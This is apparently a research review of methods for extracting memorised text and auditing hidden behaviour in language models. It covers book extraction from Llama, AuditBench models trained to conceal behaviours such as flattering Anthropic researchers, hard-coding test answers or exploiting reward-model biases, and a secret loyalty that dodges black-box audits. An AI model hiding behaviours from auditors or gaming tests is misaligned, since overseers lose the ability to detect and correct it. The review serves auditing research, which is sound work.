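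### How much text open-weight models reproduce

Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia models on 10,000 emails from the Enron corpus, part of the models' training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails' suffixes from the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 3.07% from the 12-billion-parameter one. With unlimited sampling, the rates rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. A single greedy attempt therefore missed most of the suffixes these models could reproduce, and it missed a greater number in the larger model.

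However, sampling only a few times can do worse than greedy decoding. If success has to be 99.9% certain, the smaller Pythia model needs more than 169 samples per email to match the greedy rate.

With unlimited samples, a model could also produce text by luck. To check this, Hayes and colleagues repeated the calculation on 10,000 emails that the model hadn't seen. With 500,000 samples and a required success probability of 90%, the rate was 0.3% for unseen emails and 4.4% for training emails. The unseen emails came from a collection built to test spam filters, so they may have been harder to predict than office correspondence for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

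#### Whole books

Averages over a dataset can hide the fact that a model has stored a single work almost completely. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models with published weights. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and computed the probability of the second half of the window (the suffix) given the first. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one suffix whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

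Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data. But it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table gives coverage at three levels of probability for *Harry Potter* and for *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel from the same collection.

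| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

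All three models had trained on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data is a poor predictor of whether a model can reproduce it. Fragments of popular books also appear all over the web, and this repetition probably explains part of the difference between the two novels.

In the same experiments, the amount of extractable text depended heavily on prefix length. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B at a probability of at least 0.1% with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. The weights were the same in both tests, so a researcher who had tried only short prefixes would have concluded that the model stored little of the book.

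Cooper and colleagues ruled out the possibility that a longer prefix makes any text easier to predict. They tested *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after the model's training, and its coverage stayed at 0% for every prefix length, apart from the copyright notice. Some books in the training data had sections that no prefix recovered, even at 800 tokens. Those sections may not be in the weights, or they may need a different cue.

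#### One book from its first few words

The window test supplies correct text at every step. Cooper and colleagues also tried to generate *Harry Potter* without this help. They prompted Llama 3.1 70B with "Mr. and Mrs. D", the beginning of the book's first sentence, and generated 50 tokens at a time using beam search, which follows several promising continuations in parallel and keeps the most probable. After that prompt, they gave the model no more of the book's text, only up to 3,000 tokens of its own earlier output as context.

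The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. A word-by-word comparison gave a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match, and most differences were in formatting. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so the researchers' program removed the stop signal and inserted the next chapter heading.

The premise of the case for generation clearly holds here, because six tokens were enough to recover a whole book. No published weight reader or activation decoder has recovered text close to this length from parameters. But Cooper and colleagues chose the book because their first test showed that the model stored nearly all of it, and they describe the result as an extreme case.

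### Separating memorised text from predictable text

A model can produce the right words without having stored them. If a prompt contains a sentence and asks the model to repeat it, the model will succeed whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Less obvious procedures have the same flaw. One earlier method searches for a short, often meaningless prompt that makes a model output a given sentence, and treats success as evidence of memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, used it to make Llama 2 13B output a famous quotation by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and then a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

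Their remedy is to score comparable text that the model can't have seen. If $N$ such passages serve as controls and $s$ is the passage under test, they compute

$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls scoring at least as high as } s}{N+1}$$

A small value means almost no unseen passage is as easy for the model to generate as $s$. If $s$ were an unseen passage of the same kind, its rank among the $N+1$ scores would be random, so the value would be 0.01 or lower at most 1% of the time. The calculation becomes less reliable as the controls differ more from $s$.

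The researchers applied this to OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. They compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of its training with 5,000 from 2024. With greedy decoding and 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, but it also completed 1.84% of the 2024 passages, which counted as false positives. About 24% of the apparent extraction rate could therefore be explained by prediction alone. With 50-token suffixes, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only 2024 passage the model completed turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

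Short suffixes thus give higher extraction rates but weaker evidence. To count as memorised, a 10-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95, while a 50-token suffix needed only 9 in a million. When the researchers allowed a false-positive rate of about 0.1% and subtracted it from the result, 2.64% of the 50-token suffixes counted as memorised, compared with 1.06% of the 10-token ones.

#### Text in the weights that sampling won't reach

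For individual books, Cooper and colleagues used a newer book by the same author as the control. After removing quotations from older works, they took the highest probability of any passage in the newer book as the threshold for the older one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$.

A 50-token suffix with a probability of only $10^{-21}$ still averages about 38% per token (as a geometric mean). No passage in the newer books was that predictable throughout. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

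Generating a suffix with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ samples for 95% certainty. At a thousand samples per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 samples per passage, only 12.3% of the book could be generated word for word, or 18.7% if the output could differ by up to five tokens. So most of the text that the model had apparently stored could not practically be recovered by sampling from the natural prefix, although someone who already had the book could detect traces of it with a single run per passage.

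The 68.5% is less certain than the 12.3%. The threshold comes from one comparison book and has no known error rate. Reviews and summaries in the training data could also make an old book's plot easier to predict even if the model hasn't stored its wording, and a new comparison book doesn't control for that. But when the researchers raised the threshold 100,000-fold, the share was still 55.6%, so the estimate doesn't depend mainly on passages close to the threshold.

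Beam search can sometimes find in one attempt a suffix that random sampling would produce once in a thousand. The number of random samples needed is therefore an upper limit on the effort of extraction for someone who has the right prefix.

### A memory trained to continue its sources

The training method also affects how much text a model can reproduce. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, train a separate transformer to serve as the long-term memory of a frozen language model. Both process the same text in parallel, and the system mixes their predictions for the next token $y$:

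$$P(y) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{base}}(y) + \alpha\,P_{\text{memory}}(y)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the influence of the memory.

The memory learns from a retriever that is used only during training, so whatever the memory learns is in its parameters. For each position in the training text, the retriever finds the positions with the most similar internal vectors and predicts the next token from the tokens that followed them. The memory is trained both to match these predictions and to predict the actual next token.

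Wei and colleagues tested whether this makes training text easier to recover. They trained a memory with 1.7 billion parameters on a biology dataset and compared it with a model of the same size that had ordinary further training on the same data with the same budget. Each test had 1,024 prompts, with one greedy attempt per prompt.

In the first test, the models received a task description, a protein sequence and the first eight tokens of the answer. The memory reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly in 49.7% of cases, and the ordinary model in 42.4%. In the second test, the models had to continue a text with a hidden four-word span. The memory's continuation began with the exact span in 56.5% of cases, compared with 22.6% for the ordinary model.

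Part of the second gap comes from where the words appear. When the span could appear anywhere in the output, the memory produced it in 64.5% of cases and the ordinary model in 36.0%. The ordinary model had evidently learned many of the phrases but was less likely to start its output with them.

Since both models had the same data, the results are good evidence that the retriever's votes made training text easier to reproduce, but weaker evidence about how much text the memory stores. This is because many of the continuations are stock phrases, such as a statement that a code "identifies the enzyme's function", and there was no control with unseen text. Only 30 of the prompts in the first test had a continuation that appeared just once in the training data. The memory completed 11 of these and the ordinary model 6, a difference that would arise by chance about 23% of the time.

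### Harvesting facts

Facts are harder to measure than passages because a model can state the same fact in many ways. A question about the Space Needle can test whether the model places it in Seattle, but a list of questions covers only the facts the researcher thought to ask about.

In 2024, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues built GPTKB, a collection of statements generated from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked the model for facts about one subject, each as a subject, a relation and an object. When an object was itself a named thing, such as a person or place, they asked the model for facts about that too, and kept repeating the process. This produced roughly 100 million statements about 2.9 million entities.

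In this procedure, the model's answers supply the next cues, much as the text of *Harry Potter* did. It can find subjects that no researcher would have listed, but it will miss any subject the model never mentions. Errors can also spread, because if the model invents a person, the procedure adds that person to the queue and then prompts the model for more facts about them.

#### Stored, true or invented

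Comparing a model's statements with an encyclopedia shows whether they are true, but not whether the model stored them. When the goal is to read content from the weights, a falsehood reproduced faithfully from the training data counts as a successful recovery, while a true fact guessed from a person's name does not.

A better test could adapt the comparison with unseen text, which Cooper and colleagues applied only to passages. Suppose a model gives London as a certain chemist's birthplace. The researcher could ask the same question about 99 invented chemists with similar names and record the probability of "London" each time. If 20 of the invented names score at least as high as the real one, the formula gives $21/100$, and the answer may be only a guess based on the name. If none does, the formula gives $1/100$, which is fairly good evidence that the model links this chemist with London.

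The controls have to match the real subject closely. If an invented name sounds Norwegian, almost any answer of "London" for the real subject would look stored. For someone famous, a convincing match may not exist.

Asking the same question repeatedly takes less work but, as with activation decoders, it doesn't catch guesses that stay the same every time. Reversing the question isn't decisive either, because the model may recall a stored fact in only one direction, as with ROME's edits. Failing the reversed question therefore doesn't mean that the model made up the original answer.

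When the training data is public, the researcher can also search it for the statement. If the statement is there, the model could have learned it from the data. The researcher can then test whether it did by comparing the probability the model assigns to the statement with the probabilities it assigns to similar statements that are not in the data.

### Supplying the cue as an activation difference

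When nobody knows a suitable text cue, a researcher can try to supply one inside the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does this for models whose original version is also available. The method feeds 10,000 ordinary texts to both versions and subtracts their residual-stream vectors at the middle layer. For token position $j$, the average difference is

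$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

The researchers use only the first five tokens of each text. The texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning data, so a consistent difference must come from a change that affects the model on almost any input.

They then have the fine-tuned model answer ordinary requests while adding a multiple of this difference to its vectors at every token:

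$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar\delta_j$$

This technique is called steering. A larger $\alpha$ makes the fine-tuning show more strongly, but eventually the text stops making sense. An automated search finds the largest $\alpha$ at which a language model still rates the output as coherent.

Steering often made the hidden subject obvious. One model had learned a preference for cats from training data that contained only number sequences. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model began to write about a "cozy cat coffee". A model trained to give risky financial advice answered the same request with advice to triple the risk. The output resembled the fine-tuning data in general content and format, but the method isn't designed to reproduce individual training texts word for word.

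The study covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and the rest had learned bad advice, a preference or a secret word. To measure how informative the differences were, the researchers gave an investigating agent based on GPT-5 the steered answers and lists of words decoded from the differences. The agent could also question both versions of the model. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only ask questions, and specific details more than 30 times as well.

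If the factor of 30 compares success rates, the other agents succeeded at most about 3% of the time, and the agent with the differences could still have failed often. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, for example, that agent correctly described technical cooking instructions with a scientific tone and received 3 out of 5.

#### Why narrow fine-tuning exaggerates the traces

These models were unusually easy to read because all of their fine-tuning examples had something in common. If every document is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by making baking-related text more likely on any input, and the average difference captures this constant tendency. When the researchers tested this explanation by removing the tendency from the activations, the model's predictions became worse on the fine-tuning data but better on unrelated text, as one would expect if it had overfitted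 to the shared subject.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect, although the model sometimes learned its intended content less well. A fact that appears in a few documents among millions should leave an even weaker constant trace. Steering by the average difference is therefore better suited to finding the theme of a narrow fine-tuning run than to recovering individual facts from a broadly trained model. The researchers also warn that results on narrowly fine-tuned models may not carry over to ordinary chat training. The same warning applies to many tests of weight readers and activation decoders, because those tests use adapters or models trained on a single topic, behaviour or secret.

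## Generation and internal readouts tried on the same hidden content

Scores for weight readers, activation decoders and sampling usually come from different models with different hidden content, so comparing them shows little about which method works best. A fairer test gives every method the same hidden content and the same number of guesses. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) came closest to this in *AuditBench*. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one hidden behaviour, and measured how often an investigating agent found the behaviour with different tools.

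### How the AuditBench models hide a behaviour

Some of the 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in nearly every conversation. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular contexts. Each behaviour is in four models, one for each combination of two ways of implanting it and two ways of training a model to conceal it.

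Half of the models were trained on transcripts of 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half were trained on 40,000 synthetic documents about a fictional model that has the behaviour, and were told to play that model. Training on documents puts a description of the behaviour into the weights, while training on transcripts only changes how the model acts. This resembles the difference between recitation adapters and behavioural adapters. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before any concealment training, models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in about half of their answers to test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on transcripts.

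To train models in concealment, the researchers used an automated questioner to extract confessions and a language model to rewrite them so that they revealed nothing. They trained some models on the rewritten replies alone (supervised fine-tuning) and the others with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also makes the original confessions less probable.

The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target model in all 13 configurations and had one extra tool in 12 of them. After 25,000 tokens of investigation it submitted ten guesses, and the run succeeded if a language model judged that any of them described the behaviour. The agent made 16 runs on each target in each configuration.

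### Sampling tools against internal tools

Five of the tools used activations: the logit lens, activation oracles, a sparse autoencoder, and two kinds of steering. The others worked through text. They let the agent choose the first words of the target's reply (prefilling), have the target write the user's next message (user sampling), or have the target continue plain text outside any conversation (text completion). The agent could also read conversations from Petri, another automated auditor.

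The last three tools were scaffolded versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion. In these, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs, ran the target on all of them and gave the agent the results.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best results came from scaffolded text completion (58.0%), scaffolded user sampling (53.2%) and scaffolded prefilling (51.6%). When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, no better than chat. The results depended heavily on how the target had learned its behaviour.

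| Target trained on | Concealment training | Internal tools, average difference from chat alone | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised | +6.7 points | 86.6% |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points | 82.6% |
| Transcripts | Supervised | Less than 1 point | About 31% on average for both transcript types |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points | |

The 31% follows from the overall score of 58.0%, since each type has 14 models. Text completion works so well on the document-trained models because they were trained to continue plain text that describes the behaviour. In effect, they reproduce part of their training data. Transcript-trained models were not trained on such descriptions. On transcript-trained models with KTO, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and no tool improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

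The comparison was also uneven. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and the oracle always decoded activations from the same 50 general prompts, and the agent couldn't choose others. The scaffolded tools used new inputs on every call and accepted a hint from the agent about what to try. A general prompt may never activate a bias about one country's foreign policy. AuditBench therefore shows that these text tools, with their better cues, beat these internal tools, but not that activations contain less information than text does. Running the oracle on activations from the scaffolded inputs would be a closer comparison.

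One group of models is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On the version trained on documents with supervised concealment, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the oracle. With scaffolded prefilling it found it in 15 runs, and with scaffolded text completion also in 15. The sparse autoencoder and the oracle pointed to the subject, and the agent then questioned the model about it.

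For the models that flatter Anthropic researchers, no internal tool helped. Scaffolded user sampling succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one. When the models wrote users' messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the missing cue. The transcript-trained result is surprising because that training computed its loss only on the assistant's messages. Shenoy and colleagues trained their adapter the same way and gave this as the reason it never named a cipher. The flattering replies may have mentioned Anthropic, which could explain the surprising result, but Sheshadri and colleagues don't test this.

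### Why a good clue may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested every tool without the agent. In one test, a language model made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour from a fixed set of the tool's outputs. In another, a model that already knew the behaviour judged whether single outputs were strong evidence of it. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

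The gap arises partly because recognising a clue is easier than drawing the right conclusion from it. One model writes code that passes tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

The agent also underused some tools. It never called text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Text completion without scaffolding succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably brought out.

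Steering the target model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate with this tool was 22.3%, well below its rate with chat alone. With Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the target about a third as often as usual and scored 30.9%. A more capable agent might make better use of the same outputs, so the ranking may partly reflect the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, rather than the tools.

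Results from a different set of models also vary with the target. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answer clinical questions and had an agent look for them. Three internal tools helped on models with racial biases, but steering lowered the recovery score by 0.21 on models with age biases. Using text alone, the agent tended to do better on models that stated their own bias more often (correlation 0.79). A ranking of tools may therefore depend on how often the chosen models state their biases. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with ones that arise naturally.

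### Other scores on the same benchmark

Shenoy and colleagues used the same agent when they compared their introspection adapter (59%) with the next-best tool (53%). The best internal tool scored 44%. But after the AuditBench models were released, Sheshadri and colleagues discovered that an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had taught models to write a user's message instead of a reply. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments. The best text tool now scores 58.0%. Shenoy and colleagues' 53% probably dates from before the correction, in which case they measured their adapter's 6-point lead on models that have since been replaced. Only a new run would show whether any lead remains.

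*LoRAcles* claims the best result on AuditBench, but this is harder to check because the abstract gives no figure. ceselder (2026) reports scores for one such weight reader in *blessed_run_2*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The reader described 56 models, and for 78.6% of them at least one of six answers matched the true behaviour. On average, answers matched 56.0% of the time.

Neither number is comparable with the agent's 58.0%. The reader was tested on the smaller Qwen3-14B versions of the AuditBench models and received their weight updates, which the agent never had. The reader made six attempts at a description, while the agent submitted ten guesses after an investigation, and a different language model judged the answers. The reader's AuditBench score is also likely to be somewhat too high, because ceselder chose this checkpoint partly for that score. The card's results for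 the four training types add up to 31 of 56 models, but 78.6% is 44 of 56, so the breakdown must follow a stricter rule.

The wording of the correct answer also affects scores. ceselder warns in the model card for a related reader, *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, that loose paraphrases of the true behaviour raise scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. That reader found a match for 48.2% of the models in six attempts, but only 13.1% of its single answers were correct.

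Boëlle and colleagues used yet another measure, the rate at which the model states its behaviour when asked, with no agent involved. Averaging weights raised that rate by 4.7 points.

Some failures on the Qwen versions may occur because the models show their hidden behaviour only weakly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them against criteria set in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only 7 of the 13 passed, so finding nothing in one of the other six may be an accurate result.

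### Secret words and secret knowledge

Cywiński and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2025 on models that each used one piece of hidden knowledge in their answers but denied having it. Some, for example, gave replies suited to a female user but wouldn't confirm that the user was a woman. Another language model then guessed the hidden knowledge from each technique's output alone.

Supplying the opening words of the model's reply was the best technique in most of these settings. A model that denies a secret when asked may still continue a sentence that presupposes it, since refusal depends mainly on how the reply begins. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders did comparatively well on Taboo models, whose secret is a single word and can therefore appear in a ranked list of words.

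Activation oracles also do well on Taboo models, with up to 94% exact answers in Bersia and Gaintseva's tests. But that figure comes from cooperative models, which give hints to help someone guess the word, so it doesn't show that the oracle beats generation. A fair baseline would have another language model guess from the hints alone. The oracle's advantage should be clearest on prompts that produce no hints, since the other model would then have no evidence to guess from.

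These secrets are all single words or attributes that affect many of the model's replies, which helps every method. None of them resembles a page of text or a large set of facts.

### Keeping only the strongest direction of a weight update

One hybrid method uses the weights to isolate hidden content and generation to read it. It starts from the difference between the fine-tuned and the original weights, applies SVD to each matrix, and discards everything except the strongest component:

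$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \Delta W_1 = \sigma_1\,u_1 v_1^{\top}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the strength of a component, $v_i$ its input direction and $u_i$ its output direction. The researcher adds $\Delta W_1$ to the original model and asks the resulting model about itself. The model's later layers turn the output direction into words, so the researcher doesn't need to train a decoder.

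This rank-one truncation discards much less than it might seem to. The stable rank of a matrix,

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

measures how evenly its strength is spread over its components. In one AuditBench adapter it was mostly between 1 and 2, which means that the strongest component held at least half of the total squared strength in most matrices.

The method's developers hoped that this component would contain the hidden behaviour and that the weaker ones would contain the concealment. This is more plausible for AuditBench because its makers trained the concealment as a separate adapter and added it to the first. But if the two adapters use overlapping directions, the strongest component will mix both, as in the example with two stored items.

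To test the method, the developers asked each of the 56 truncated models 15 general questions about unusual traits, and GPT-5 made ten guesses at the behaviour from the answers. GPT-5 found the behaviour in 85% to 98% of the document-trained models, depending on the concealment training, but in only 18% to 38% of the transcript-trained ones. In one published example, the full model gave a vague answer about hedging too much. The truncated model answered that it might be too agreeable towards people with certain professional affiliations, which is close to its actual favouritism towards Anthropic researchers.

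The gap between document and transcript training fits the idea that truncation removes concealment. At best, the method restores the model as it was before it was trained to conceal, and at that stage only the document-trained models revealed much. This explanation is unproven. It would help to test whether the model still reveals the hidden content when only the second component is kept, or when the whole update is weakened by the same amount. The high scores also aren't directly comparable with the AuditBench agent's, because GPT-5 made the guesses and the method needs the original weights.

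Running a model with only the strongest direction may work better than having a separate reader describe that direction. ceselder's variable-rank reader identified 8.9% of the AuditBench models when it received only the strongest direction for each matrix, compared with 35.7% when it received 32. The tests used different questions and numbers of guesses, but 8.9% is far below truncation's results on document-trained models. The reader receives one side of each outer product without its strength, while the truncated model uses the whole component.

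Truncation to a single direction failed on a model that had learned to exploit 52 supposed biases in reward models. With one component per matrix, the guesses included none of the 52. With two or three components, they included 3 out of a possible 10. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter got a replica of this model to admit 16 of the 52 across 100 questions, compared with only 2 without the adapter. The adapter found more individual behaviours but never identified the underlying aim of pleasing reward models, whereas guesses from the three-component version did mention reward models.

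### Facts a model can recognise but doesn't generate

Hidden behaviours are a special case, because somebody trained the models to conceal them. Ordinary facts can also be hard to generate. *Inside-Out*, a 2025 paper by Gekhman and colleagues, measures this by comparing two ways of scoring the same candidate answers. For a question with a set $C$ of correct answers and a set $I$ of incorrect ones, a scoring method $s$ gets the score

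$$K_s = \frac{\left|\{(c,i)\in C\times I : s(c) > s(i)\}\right|}{|C|\,|I|}$$

which is the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. One scoring method is the probability that the model assigns to the answer's words. The other is a probe trained to judge from the model's activations whether an answer is correct.

In three models with published weights, the probe's score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the score from output probabilities. In some cases the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, but the model didn't generate it once in 1,000 samples. A text that doesn't appear in 1,000 samples very probably has less than a 0.3% chance of appearing in each one.

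This is clear evidence that a model's failure to generate a fact doesn't prove the fact is absent. But the probe can't recover the fact unaided either, because it only ranks answers and someone has to include the right one. Its training questions may also teach it something about which kinds of answers tend to be correct. The probe could be the better tool when a person already has a short list of possible answers, but it can't supply them.

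In 2023, Berglund and colleagues found another limit, which they named the reversal curse: models trained on statements of the form "A is B" generally couldn't answer questions that start from B. They fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. GPT-4 named a celebrity's mother correctly 79% of the time, but when given the mother's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time.

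Associative memories have the same asymmetry, but generation can still recover the content if the searcher can list the possible keys. Someone who wants to know whose mother a certain woman is could ask the model for the mother of every well-known person and look for her name. This is slow but simple for celebrities, and impossible when the key could be any string of words.

### Sixteen secret strings that are easy to check and hard to find

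A 2026 experiment tested this last situation in small feed-forward networks. Each network learned to recognise 16 secret binary strings and reject all others. The researchers then tried to recover the strings. Most of their search methods ran the network on a starting string, changed one or two bits at a time, and kept the changes that raised the network's score.

Half of the networks learned to tell the secrets from random strings. The rest also trained on near misses, which were secrets with a few bits changed. The table shows how many secrets the best search method recovered, as a range over four types of nonlinear function.

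| Hidden layers | Random negatives | With near misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.75–16 | 12.75–16 |
| 2 | 13.75–16 | 0.25–4.25 |
| 3 | 9.5–14.5 | 0.25–2 |

All the networks had memorised their secrets almost perfectly, so the low numbers in the last column reflect failures to recover the secrets. With random negatives, a nearly right string tends to score higher than a mostly wrong one, so the search can approach the secret gradually. Training on near misses removes this difference in scores. For one type of three-layer network, the best search found about 0.5 secrets, compared with about 0.3 expected from random guessing with the same amount of computation.

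The researchers also trained a transformer to read the secrets from the weights, using thousands of other networks with known secrets. With 64-bit strings and three layers, its 16 most probable guesses included an average of 1.82 secrets, and its top 1,024 included 3.28. Searching from strings read off the first layer's weights found 1.68, and the other search methods found almost none. This is a small advantage for reading weights. With 34-bit strings, the transformer's top 1,024 guesses included an average of 0.04 secrets, fewer than the search found. It had memorised its training networks instead of learning a general method.

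Language models may be easier to search than these networks, which have no text, grammar or related facts that might supply a partial cue. Still, the experiment shows that hidden content can resist both generation and internal readouts without anyone designing it to. The secrets are inputs, like the keys of a memory or the trigger of a backdoor, and a network can recognise an input it cannot produce. People can also make content hard to find on purpose. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models with a trigger-dependent loyalty that five sampling techniques failed to detect whenever the auditor didn't know whom it favoured.

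### The methods side by side

The scores below come from tests with different targets, judges and numbers of guesses, so only the first three rows, which use the same agent and models, can be compared directly.

| Method | Access needed | Target | Score | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with chat alone | Outputs | AuditBench, Llama 3.3 70B | 35.5% | Misses behaviours that need a particular context |
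| Agent with scaffolded text completion | Outputs, including plain-text continuation | Same | 58.0% | Little or no gain on models trained on transcripts |
| Agent with internal tools (average of five) | Activations | Same, only document training with supervised concealment | 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone | No clear gain on the other three types |
| Agent with introspection adapter | Weights, and labelled fine-tuned models for training | AuditBench, probably before the correction | 59% | Reports behaviours the model doesn't have |
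| LoRAcle reader | Original and fine-tuned weights, and thousands of labelled adapters | AuditBench, Qwen3-14B | 78.6% with six answers, 56.0% per answer | Invents descriptions |
| Rank-one truncation, then generation | Original and fine-tuned weights, outputs | AuditBench adapters | 85–98% for documents, 18–38% for transcripts | Fails when the model has many secrets or never described them |
| Repeated sampling | Outputs | Factual questions | No correct answer in 1,000 samples for some facts the probe ranks first | Very low probability of the right words |
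| Search over inputs | A network that scores any input | 16 strings, three layers, near misses | 0.25–2 of 16 | No partial reward to follow |
| Trained weight reader | Weights, and thousands of labelled networks | 16 strings of 64 bits, three layers | 1.82 of 16 in 16 guesses | Memorises its training networks |
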